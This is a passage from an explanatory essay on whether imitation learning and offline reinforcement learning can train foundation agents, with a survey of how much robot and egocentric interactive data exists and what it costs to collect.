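# Scarce interactive data, and whether imitation and offline reinforcement learning can train foundation agents

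## The question, the basic terms and the argument to be tested

A foundation agent is a single pretrained model meant to make decisions across many tasks and environments, with little further training for each. The idea comes from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs without separate training for each task. A foundation agent would be similarly versatile at choosing actions, so the same model might move a robot arm, play an unfamiliar game and balance the load on a power grid.

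Language models learn from text that people had already written for their own reasons. An agent has to learn from interactive data, meaning records of what an agent observed, what it did and what followed, and people have kept far fewer of these. Two established methods train models on existing records of this kind. Imitation learning trains a model to copy what a competent person or program did, and offline reinforcement learning trains it to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. It is an open question whether either method can produce a foundation agent from the data that exist, or from data that people could realistically collect.

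### Why text supplies its own answers

Engineers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next word throughout a very large body of text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the fragment "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The next word in the original text is "all", so the training program computes the error as the negative logarithm of that word's probability (−ln 0.44, about 0.82) and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability. It then adds "all" to the input, and the model has to predict "the". A phrase of seven words yields six of these exercises, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers because the text already contains the correct words.

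In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, without human labels or rewards. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, summarizes the method as taking a text, removing a word, having the network guess it and correcting the network when it is wrong. This requires only a lot of text.

A model trained to predict the next word learns more than spelling and grammar. Knowing that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers helps it finish a sentence about being surrounded by them, and knowing some arithmetic helps it finish "The square root of 4 is". Jurafsky and Martin also give the example "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men. The model learns whatever regularities the text contains, including ones nobody would choose to teach. A model trained on records of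 behaviour will likewise learn the fumbling and bad habits they contain.

### What a robot's record contains

A recording of a robot arm from the start of a task to its end is a trajectory (or episode), and a single step of it is a transition. According to *Exploring the Dataset*, the documentation for DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, each step includes sensor data, an instruction in plain language, and flags for the first and last step. The action at each step is a short list of numbers. TensorFlow's *stanford hydra dataset converted externally to rlds*, a catalogue entry for 570 recordings of one make of arm, lists seven: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for closing it. Many datasets also have a reward at each step. In a robot dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, demonstrations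 get a reward of 1 on the final step.

Suppose an operator steers the arm by remote control to put a cup on a plate. With invented values, five of the steps might look like this:

| Step | Observation | Move (x, y, z, in metres) | Turn (three angles) | Close gripper | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cup on table, plate beside it, gripper open and high | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
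| 1 | Same scene, gripper a centimetre lower | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | 0, 0, 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | Fingers on either side of the cup | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 121 | Fingers touching the cup | 0, 0, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 323 | Cup on plate, gripper open | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The length is realistic. According to Hugging Face's figures for its copy of DROID, a successful episode averages about 324 steps, or about 22 seconds at 15 steps per second.

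A model can learn from a trajectory as it does from text, by predicting a hidden part from what came before. If the action at step 120 is hidden and the model sees everything before it, the record supplies the right answer, which is to close the gripper. The most obvious difference from text is that trajectories are harder to collect, since somebody had to own an arm, set up the scene and spend those 22 seconds steering. The seven numbers also mean something only for that kind of arm. A joystick or a different robot has a different list of possible actions, whereas sentences about cups and tax law can sit in the same training set. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cutting an apple: recordings of different robots doing it, or a video of a person doing it, do not easily combine into training data for a single robot policy, although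 "cutting" and "apple" are common to all of them.

The trajectory also contains only the results of actions the operator took. It includes what happened when the gripper closed at step 120, but not what would have happened if it had closed at step 110.

### The decision process

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which Yang and colleagues write as a tuple $\langle S, A, R, T, \mu, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, here every arrangement of arm, cup and plate, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. $R$ gives the reward for taking an action in a state, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

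A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule or model that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The process starts in a state $s_0$ drawn from $\mu$. At each step $t$ the policy picks an action $a_t$, the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. The return of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

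With a discount of 0.99, the cup task above has a return of $0.99^{323}$, about 0.04. If the operator had finished at step 150, the return would have been about 0.22, so discounting favours speed. With a discount of 1, the default in the TensorFlow entry, both returns would be the same. The horizon, $H$ in the formula, is the number of decisions between the start of a task and its outcome. A long horizon makes it hard to tell which of several hundred actions led to success.

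A camera captures only one view of the state, so researchers often add to the formalism a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Some real decisions fit badly even then, and *Position* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives stock markets and the game of bridge as examples. Still, nearly all the work on learning from recorded behaviour uses the formalism.

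One consequence matters for everything that follows. The probability of a trajectory under a policy is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the factor $\pi$ belongs to the agent, but it affects which states occur later. A dataset is therefore a sample of what happens under one particular policy. A new policy trained on that dataset can take a slightly different action and end up in situations that the data do not contain. Distribution shift is the difference between the training situations and those the policy encounters. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take.

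### Ways of learning a policy

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories that a competent person or program produced for copying. The learner sees states and actions and no rewards. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training. From a set $D^*$ of recorded state-action pairs, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D^*}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

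This is the error from the language example, with "state" in place of "preceding words" and "action" in place of "next word". One could describe a pretrained language model as a behaviour clone of the people whose internet writing it was trained on. This resemblance is why researchers hoped that scaling up imitation would also work for agents.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward and aims for the policy with the highest expected return. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward, changes its policy and gathers new data with the changed policy. This can take a lot of practice. Yang and colleagues cite seven days on a graphics processor to learn one Atari game from scratch.

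Many of these methods learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect after taking it, and a model that estimates Q-values is a critic. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a}\, Q^*(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action available afterwards. At step 120 of the cup task, closing the gripper has a high Q-value and flinging the arm sideways has a low one, although both have an immediate reward of zero.

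Offline reinforcement learning has the same goal, but the agent learns from a fixed dataset of earlier interactions and cannot try anything new. In principle this improves on imitation, since rewards allow the agent to pick out and combine the better parts of mixed-quality recordings. The difficulty is that the maximum in the equation runs over all actions, including ones that nobody took in that state. For those, the critic's estimate is a guess that the agent cannot correct by trying the action. Offline methods therefore usually penalise policies or value estimates that stray far from the data.

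### The proposal

Liu and colleagues make the clearest case for moving beyond these two methods in a 2024 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They define foundation agents as "generally capable agents across physical and virtual worlds" and give them three characteristics. Such an agent has a unified representation of the states, actions, feedback and workings of the environment that make up a decision process. It has one policy interface for all tasks, from robotics and games to healthcare. It also makes decisions interactively, which includes reasoning about behaviour, handling chance and uncertainty, and sometimes dealing with other agents that compete or cooperate.

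In an appendix, they distinguish foundation agents from two other kinds of agent. A traditional agent learns one task through reinforcement or imitation learning and has to start from scratch on the next. The language-model agents of the time were built around a language model and mainly did linguistic or knowledge-based work. A foundation agent may contain a language model but does not have to.

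Their roadmap has three stages, each with a counterpart in the history of language models. First, developers collect large amounts of interactive data from the internet (YouTube videos, tutorials, audio), physical environments or simulators. Second, they pretrain a model on these data with self-supervision and adapt it to particular tasks through further training or prompting. Third, they align the agent with language models to supply knowledge of the world and human values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is inexact. They observe that text generation gives all language tasks a common form, but nothing comparable unites the tasks of a thermostat, a surgeon and a chess player (the examples are not theirs).

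### Four things an "unlabelled" dataset may lack

The pretraining stage is supposed to run on a large dataset that is "unlabeled" and probably suboptimal. Suboptimal data come from agents that were unskilled, exploring, failing or pursuing another goal. "Unlabeled" is harder to define because it can refer to at least four kinds of missing information, and a method that handles one may not handle another.

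The data may lack rewards. *Self-supervised Pretraining for Decision Foundation Model* (Liu, Jiao and Zhang, 2024), a survey, describes unlabelled data in this sense, as data without task-specific reward. Behaviour cloning can still use such data, but offline reinforcement learning can use them only if someone adds rewards afterwards. Even when the data include rewards, those rewards may carry little information. If every demonstration gets a reward of 1 on its last step, for example, the rewards distinguish a skilful demonstration from a clumsy one only by its length.

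The data may lack actions, as video usually does. Yang and colleagues note that a video generally has no explicit record of the actions that led from one frame to the next, and no reward to mark one video as better than another. A video of someone pouring tea, for example, does not include the seven-number list that would record each action. Neither imitation nor offline reinforcement learning can use such data directly. The roadmap gives this problem little attention. It counts YouTube among the sources of interactive data, yet the trajectories in its pretraining formula are sequences of states *and actions*. To use the video, one would have to infer the actions or choose a method that does not need them.

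The data may lack task descriptions, so that it shows what the agent did but not what it was meant to do. In the Hugging Face copy of DROID, for example, 57,639 successful episodes have 53,086 distinct task entries, while 14,268 failed episodes have only 52. An operator's failed attempt could be instructive, but it is hard to learn from without knowing what the operator was trying to do.

Lastly, the data may not be labelled by quality. The quality of laboratory datasets is known because researchers generated them with a program whose skill they had set. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts such datasets into six grades, from best to worst: expert; near-expert, which is expert behaviour with some noise in the actions; mixed, recorded at intervals while a program was learning; weak; exploratory; and random. Logs from a warehouse or a hospital aren't sorted this way. Behaviour cloning, which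 treats every recorded action as correct, will copy bad actions along with good ones.

Rewards and quality labels overlap but differ. A quality label rates a whole trajectory by how well the agent did what it was trying to do, while a reward is given for a single step and depends on the task, so a flawless recording of someone opening a drawer gets no reward if the task is to close it.

Some of these gaps can be filled later. Yang and colleagues suggest "hindsight relabelling", in which people or models add task descriptions, actions or rewards to existing recordings. This takes work, and the inferred labels may be wrong.

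### The argument, premise by premise

With these distinctions in hand, the argument against relying on imitation and offline reinforcement learning runs roughly as follows.

1. Language and vision models owe their generality to pretraining on internet-scale data.
2. A foundation agent needs interactive data on a comparable scale.
3. Interactive data on that scale are not available.
4. Imitation learning needs good demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning needs rewards and coverage.
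5. So neither method is enough by itself to train a foundation agent.
6. Self-supervised pretraining can use the data that remain, the unlabelled and suboptimal ones.

This is a reconstruction, and Liu and colleagues argue some parts of it much more fully than others. They assert the importance of scale and the parallel with internet text. They also say explicitly that collecting demonstrations, whether from people or from reinforcement-learning programs, is costly and slow. Their discussion of data gives no specific reason against offline reinforcement learning, which the conclusion simply mentions alongside imitation learning. The point that offline reinforcement learning needs rewards and coverage would come from the literature on that method, though the survey does mention two known problems with it, error propagation and overestimated values.

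Several of the premises are open to doubt before any data come in. The generality of language models may owe as much to the uniform format of text as to its quantity. If so, collecting trajectories in a hundred incompatible formats would not reproduce it. An agent also may not need interactive data on the scale of the internet if it can get most of its knowledge elsewhere. Yang and colleagues note that there are countless articles and videos on how to play Atari games. A model that has learned from them may need far less play.

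The last premise has the least support in the paper itself. Liu and colleagues present a case study in which they pretrained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on five simulated movement tasks and five Atari games, then fine-tuned it on one new movement task and one new game. The new movement task was to make a simulated walker walk, and the pretraining tasks had already included making the same walker stand and run. They report one training run and compare it with no other method, so the case study shows that the pipeline can be run but gives no evidence that it beats the alternatives.

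The case study also blurs the distinction that the argument draws, because its pretraining objective, predicting the next action, is behaviour cloning on data of mixed quality. The difference is that the clone serves as a starting point rather than the finished policy. Fine-tuning then reintroduced rewards. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as the usual pattern, with a large unlabelled dataset for pretraining followed by a small one with rewards or expert demonstrations. If so, self-supervised pretraining reduces the need for labelled data but does not remove it, and the remaining dispute is over how small the labelled dataset can be.

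### "Far beyond" internet text

Liu and colleagues write that real-world interactive data "scales far beyond internet text or visual data", and that this makes it impossible to rely solely on offline reinforcement learning or imitation. If the claim is that data is scarce, the wording seems backwards, because having too much data would be an odd reason for being unable to learn from it. If this is a slip, it was not corrected in the text with the ICML proceedings notice. In the sentence directly before the quoted one, which closes the paper's discussion of simulators, they describe real-world interactive data as "scarce or expensive to obtain" in fields such as robotics and self-driving.

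The sentence can be read in two ways. It may refer to all the experience in the world. Every driver, cook, nurse and delivery van constantly generates observations, actions and consequences, and together these far exceed everything ever written. A fixed dataset could hold only a sliver of them, so a method that learns only from such a dataset will always meet situations that its data left out. Alternatively, the sentence may refer only to experience that is recorded and usable, of which there is little. Others in the field usually describe the problem in this second way. *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models*, a dissertation from the California Institute of Technology, begins its list of current systems' limitations with the scarcity of large-scale interactive experience and the cost of collecting it.

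The readings are compatible, since a vast amount can happen while hardly anyone records it, but they lead to different remedies. If most experience goes unrecorded, self-supervised pretraining can't help, because there are no recordings to pretrain on. The remedy would be more sensors, more operators, simulators, or agents that gather their own data. If plenty of recordings exist without rewards, actions or quality marks, pretraining on them is the right thing to try. Liu and colleagues need this second situation to hold, because their next sentence recommends self-supervised pretraining as a way to harness "large and unlabeled interactive data". Their claim that interactive data are unavailable must therefore mean that *labelled* data are unavailable, or there would be nothing to pretrain on. The argument then depends on how much recorded data lacks labels, and on which labels are missing.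 That amount probably differs a great deal between a robot arm, a video site and a web browser.

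## How much interactive data exists, compared with text

People have written far more than any developer has yet used to train a model. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. The estimate covers only text good enough to train on and allows for developers using the same text more than once. It is rough, and the summary from Epoch AI, the research institute behind the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

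*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) still relied on the figure of 300 trillion tokens in October 2026. By then the largest models were training on tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps a tenth of the stock. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion, or a thousandth of it. Potter sees no equivalent stock of good, public data for training robots. This is the third premise of the argument against relying on imitation and offline reinforcement learning. Existing recordings support it, although the size of the shortage depends heavily on what one counts.

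### Robots, handheld grippers and head cameras

In teleoperation, an operator steers a robot by remote control, as in the cup example, and the robot's movements are recorded exactly. Fifty people spent twelve months collecting the 350 hours in DROID, a public dataset. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other public collections. AgiBot World, collected with 100 robots, has 2,976 hours, and Open X-Embodiment, which pools 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, has between 2,000 and 3,000. Even by the paper's generous count, public robot data totals only about 20,000 hours, roughly what a single laboratory may hold privately.

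A second kind of recording needs no robot. A person does the task while wearing or holding a device that measures how the hand or gripper moves. The largest such collection belongs to Generalist, a company that trains robot models and sells access to them. Its November 2025 announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, reports 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million. According to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, the company's "data hands" are wearable pincers that capture small movements along with video. Generalist compared this collection with the largest robotics datasets in its first announcement, but explained in its second that the pretraining data contain no robot data, so the comparison was between different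 kinds of data. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has pretrained a model on over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, according to the newsletter topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

Egocentric video, from a camera worn by a person doing a task, is the cheapest and most plentiful kind of interactive data. The data card for *Egocentric-100K* lists 100,405 hours of manual labour, which Ma and colleagues trace to 14,228 workers wearing head cameras. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) contains a million hours of video, much of it from the web, and over 800,000 of them are first-person. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on a private collection of more than a million hours. An ordinary camera doesn't measure movement, so software has to estimate hand positions from the images, and Deng and Zhou acknowledge that these estimates introduce errors.

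The number in a dataset's name may be a target. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a first release of 10,124 hours of skilled work, such as bricklaying and watch repair. Accounts conflict on how much of EgoSuite-Open100K has been released. The dataset cards for its two parts, Lightwheel's *EgoStandard* and *EgoPro*, list 90,000 and 10,000 hours as "planned". Stephens, in *EgoSuite-Open100K*, announced the first 10,000 hours at launch, while Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, wrote in September that Lightwheel had released all 100,000.

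| Kind of recording | Dataset | Hours | Years, running day and night | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | DROID | 350 | 0.04 | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperated robot | Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | 0.2–0.3 | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperated robot | AgiBot World | 2,976 | 0.3 | Ma and colleagues |
| Teleoperated robot | Physical Intelligence's data for its π0 model (private) | over 10,000 | over 1.1 | Ma and colleagues |
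| Handheld or wearable device | Xiaomi | over 100,000 | over 11 | topicqueue |
| Handheld or wearable device | Generalist, November 2025 (private) | 270,000 | 31 | Generalist |
| Handheld or wearable device | Generalist, April 2026 (private) | over 500,000 | over 57 | Generalist |
| Egocentric video | Ego4D, scenes of daily life | 3,670 | 0.4 | Amirian and colleagues |
| Egocentric video | HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 1.2 | Amirian and colleagues |
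| Egocentric video | EgoSuite-Open100K | 10,000 at launch, 100,000 planned | 1.1, then 11 | Stephens |
| Egocentric video | Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11 | *Egocentric-100K* |
| Egocentric and third-person video | HumanNet | 1,000,000 | 114 | Deng and Zhou |
| Egocentric video | DYNA-2 (private) | over 1,000,000 | over 114 | Dyna Robotics |

These are nearly all records of people and robots handling things. Games and web browsers, by contrast, can log every click and key press exactly, with no extra sensors. Any shortage of this data has more to do with who keeps the logs and whether they share them.

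### Turning words into years

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset he knew of from teleoperated robots, which people control remotely, contained about one year of data.

Goldberg credits the conversion to a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and explains it only by referring to "commonly-accepted metrics". Ordinary assumptions give about the same answer. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 175 million in a year without sleep. Over a hundred thousand years, that comes to 17.5 trillion tokens, which fits with Potter's "tens of trillions" for the largest models. Viewing five billion pictures at an assumed five seconds each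 would take about 800 years, so on these assumptions nearly all of the total is text.

A year has about 8,766 hours, so 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. That is about 1,750 times Generalist's 500,000 hours, which equal 57 years. At 10,000 new hours a week, the company would need almost 88,000 weeks, or about 1,700 years, to close the gap. Goldberg's own estimate, based on the pace of teleoperation in 2025, was 100,000 years.

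Both projections assume a constant pace, and even small changes in pace would alter them greatly. Generalist added at least 230,000 hours in the five months between its two announcements, or about 10,600 a week, so its pace had barely changed. If it doubled its yearly collection every year from that level, it would pass 877 million hours in about eleven years. Generalist's half million hours are about 1,400 times as many as DROID's, which date from 2024. This comparison doesn't give a fair growth rate, because DROID is public robot data and Generalist's is private data from wearable devices, but it does suggest that a 1,750-fold increase need not take centuries.

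The size of the gap also depends on which body of text is used for comparison. At the same reading speed, the entire 300 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 million years to read, making the gap 17 times as wide. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take only 15 million hours, and Generalist would reach that total in about 28 years at its present pace. Converting hours to years also depends on how many hours count as a day. Dyna Robotics describes its million hours as 170 years of "continuous waking experience", which assumes sixteen hours a day, but they come to 114 years at 24 hours a day.

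### What an hour of recording is worth

Counting recorded values instead of hours makes the gap between robot data and text look much smaller. A robot arm that logs seven action values fifteen times a second, as in the cup example, produces 378,000 values an hour, while a reader covers 20,000 tokens. If Generalist's devices logged at that rate, its half million hours would hold about 190 billion action values, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Measured in hours, the same collection is one-thirtieth the size of GPT-3's training text. Neither count measures how much there is to learn. Most action values barely differ from those a fifteenth of a second earlier, while authors usually leave out the uneventful parts.

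Recorded data can also be repetitive. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has collected about 193,000 hours (22 years) of data in four years from machines that sort packages. That is nearly twenty times the size of the π0 collection in the table. The machines have sorted over 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. A model trained on this data would learn a great deal about picking up parcels but nothing about folding laundry. Goldberg describes package sorting as work in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't.

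Ma and colleagues tried to measure redundancy directly by comparing about two hours of egocentric video with about two hours of robot data, each sampled from a 5,000-hour pool. The robots spent more time idle, moved less smoothly, and stayed within reach of a fixed workstation. Their tasks and scenes also repeated sooner. Two hours is a tiny sample, and two members of the team also built HumanNet, which supplied the video. Still, the differences are what one would expect when operators work through scripted tasks at a bench.

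Variety may therefore matter more than length. Amirian and colleagues cite Lin and others (2025), who found that a robot policy's performance in new situations rises with the number of environments and objects in its training data, while additional demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. For that reason, they collected HubEgo-100K from 12,227 people, who contributed a median of 21 minutes each. When they put the recordings in random order, the last tenth of the hours added 84 of the 3,709 nouns in the descriptions, or about 2%. They present this as evidence that new material keeps appearing, and it does, but each additional hour adds less unless collectors record in different kinds of places.

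Some hours of data aren't usable at all. *Ego Guidance* (2026), which trained robot policies on a mixture of robot data and human video, kept only DROID's successful episodes that had motion, a valid instruction and valid actions. That left about 38,000 episodes and 230 hours, 66% of the total. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful for training. Human video also raises the question of whether a robot could make the movement. Deng and Zhou call a clip "robot-ready" if software can transfer the person's motion to a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below 15 millimetres in more than 60% of the frames. An error of 15 millimetres is acceptable for reaching towards a cup but far too large for threading a needle.

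### Whether agents need as much data as language models

The gap is a problem only if an agent needs as much data as a language model. The second premise assumes this, but nobody has shown it. Developers seldom train an agent from scratch. Deng and Zhou tested their video on a model that had already learned from web text and images, and Ma and colleagues began with a model that generates video. In such cases, the recordings only have to supply what text and web images lack, such as how hard to grip or which way a lid turns.

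GEN-1, Generalist's April 2026 model, is a stronger test because the company trained it from scratch on 57 years of its own recordings. With about an hour of additional robot data for each task, it reached 99% success on several simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist acknowledges that the model cannot do every task. Robots can therefore become useful at particular jobs with far less than 100,000 years of data, although this result leaves open how much a general-purpose robot would need.

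Human learning is another reason to doubt the figure. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, not many more than Egocentric-100K contains, and can cook, tie knots, carry a full glass across a room and learn most manual jobs in weeks. But the comparison makes the data look more useful than it is, because a person starts with a body and brain that evolved for handling things, and spends those hours choosing actions, feeling the results and trying again. A model trained on head-camera video gets only the view, and someone else chose the actions.

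There is also reason to think that agents might need more data than language models. A language model can usually pick a near-synonym without doing harm, but Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Text contains many descriptions of people carrying glasses but almost no measurements of the forces involved. If a robot has to learn those forces, then the 300 trillion tokens and most of the million hours of video are of little use, and the relevant data is the far smaller stock of measured contact with real objects.

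### Whether data are still the limit

Goldberg argues that they are. He says teleoperation is slow, simulators model contact and friction too poorly for manipulation, and software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. He concludes that companies should put robots to work now, using conventional engineering to make up for what the learned models can't do, and collect data while the robots do useful work. His examples are Ambi and Waymo, whose robot taxis gather vast amounts of driving data in service. *Science Robotics*, which published his essay, has also run a debate on whether data will solve robotics.

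A heading in Generalist's 2025 announcement reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company bases this claim on its own dataset and how fast that dataset is growing. It also compared models pretrained on eight mixtures of data and reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume. The differences were small, with the worst mixture producing a prediction error less than 5% above the best on tasks requiring dexterity. This comparison alone also can't show how the effect of quality compares with that of volume.

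Each side has money at stake. Goldberg proposes deploying engineered robots and learning from their work, which is Ambi's business, and he also co-founded Jacobi Robotics. Generalist sells access to models whose main advantage over competitors' is the size of its dataset, so it gains if customers believe that it alone has solved the data problem. Dyna Robotics, which trains on video, takes a third position that suits its product, that action data are scarce but this no longer matters because video is abundant. It sees a path to 10 million hours, about 1,140 years, or just over 1% of Goldberg's gap.

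The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually outdo conventional engineering and produce general-purpose robots, but he questions when. Generalist may mean only that it can get more data whenever it wants. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that the company's newest model was still improving after eight months of pretraining, and says of the trend, "We do not yet see where that curve asymptotes." A model that keeps improving with more data is still limited by data in the ordinary sense. The company's training system could also process 6.85 years of recordings a day in 2025, so it could get through a week's collection of 10,000 hours in about four hours.

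The amount of data available also depends on who wants to use it. Generalist can add 10,000 hours in a week, about half of all public robot data by Ma and colleagues' count. A university laboratory cannot use Generalist's recordings. If it wants measured actions from real robots, it has the roughly 20,000 public hours, which are in many incompatible formats, and whatever it can afford to record itself.

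## Why interactive data are hard to collect in real settings

Cost is only one reason laboratories and companies record less interactive data than they would like. There are also ethical, legal and technical obstacles, one of which would remain even if recording were free.

### Text is a by-product of ordinary life

People write emails, recipes, court judgments and forum posts for their own reasons, so a developer only has to copy them. Ma and colleagues contrast such text with teleoperation data, which someone has to produce deliberately with a robot, an operator, a planned task and a prepared room.

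Most human decisions leave much less of a record. A machinist in a clothing factory decides thousands of times a shift how to spread, fold and feed the cloth, and normally none of this is recorded. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes one such worker under the pseudonym Zhang Li. Her factory gave its workers head-mounted cameras and offered an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) for every hour they wore one. She went on sewing exactly as before, but now her work was recorded. The record is still incomplete, because video can hardly convey force and touch, as 易 notes, and a good machinist judges by feel how hard to pull.

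Organisations usually keep logs for accounting or legal reasons. A hospital's records include the dose a doctor ordered and perhaps the patient's blood pressure beforehand, but not what the doctor noticed on walking into the room.

### Equipment and labour

Collecting data by teleoperation is slow, as DROID shows. Its 350 hours of finished recordings average seven hours per collector over a year. According to Amirian and colleagues, the collectors worked in 564 scenes, so they recorded an average of about 37 minutes in each before someone had to move the arm and set everything up again.

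Teleoperation equipment is also expensive. Ma and colleagues put even ALOHA, a low-cost design, at about $20,000 per station. *AoE* (2026), which proposes that people film their work with phones hung around their necks, estimates over $50,000 per operator for setups with industrial arms. A high estimate helps that paper's case for using phones, but the two figures are for different grades of hardware and don't conflict.

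Scaling up doesn't make any of this much cheaper, because each robot needs its own operator. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter Inside China's Machine, describes a site in Shandong with 33 collectors for 31 robots. The collectors work about seven and a half hours a day, but the site counts only takes that pass inspection, and many don't. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a centre in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou where a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50.

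The newsletter tries to work out what a usable hour of data costs at AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker that runs a large data factory in Shanghai. A typical recording lasts 10.7 seconds. A reporter watched one station make about 200 of them in a day, which is 36 minutes of data. But the company said the whole factory had made a million recordings in about nine months, which is only 6.6 minutes per robot per day when spread over 100 robots.

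| | Busy station | Factory average |
|---|---|---|
| Data per robot per day | 36 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Operator's wages per usable hour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Wear on the robot per usable hour | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
| Total | about 740–890 yuan | about 3,990–4,800 yuan |

The newsletter gives a market price of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The busy station would make a modest profit at the top of that range and a loss at the bottom, before the company paid for premises or quality checks. At the factory's average rate, an hour of data would cost at least about four times its price. This higher cost estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it includes the factory's start-up months and relies on a round number that an executive gave to a journalist. Still, idle robots seem common. When Reuters visited Liuzhou in April, about a dozen trainers were working with some of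 the centre's hundred-odd humanoids, and three staff members said the subsidised project had no clear path to profit.

Worn cameras avoid the cost of the robot, but the footage needs a lot of preparation before it can be used for training. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate, given to the newsletter ChinaTalk, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare. If that is right, a finished hour of video costs about as much as an hour of robot data sells for. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, describe preparation as a one-time computing cost that developers can automate. Market prices give their view some support. 易 reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and sellers could not sustain those prices if preparation always cost 500. The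 expert may have been thinking of custom footage with hand-checked labels. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, quotes an Nvidia product director who considers human review essential wherever hands move subtly or objects block the view.

### Trying bad actions can do harm

An agent can lose thousands of Atari games while learning to play without harming anyone. In medicine, an agent learning by trial and error would have to give some patients the wrong dose to find out what happens. Medical researchers do experiment on people, but within narrow limits. An ethics committee approves the trial in advance, the patients consent, and the trial usually compares two or three treatments when doctors don't know which is best. No committee would approve an agent that picked doses at random to learn from the results.

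Interactive data are similarly hard to collect on roads and power grids. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, even though a safety driver was at the wheel. In August 2003 a few power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, the failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Grid operators can't repeat the blackout to find out which switching decision would have contained it.

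Records from such fields therefore consist mostly of actions that competent people thought sensible at the time. They contain few serious mistakes and little about how to recover from them.

Robot companies face a milder version of the problem, because customers don't want clumsy machines on their premises. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera wants a robot to reach a capability of 70 out of 100 before it starts work in a real setting, where it can then improve towards 90 or more. The company therefore has to find the data for reaching 70 somewhere else.

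### Rewards that are missing, late or disputed

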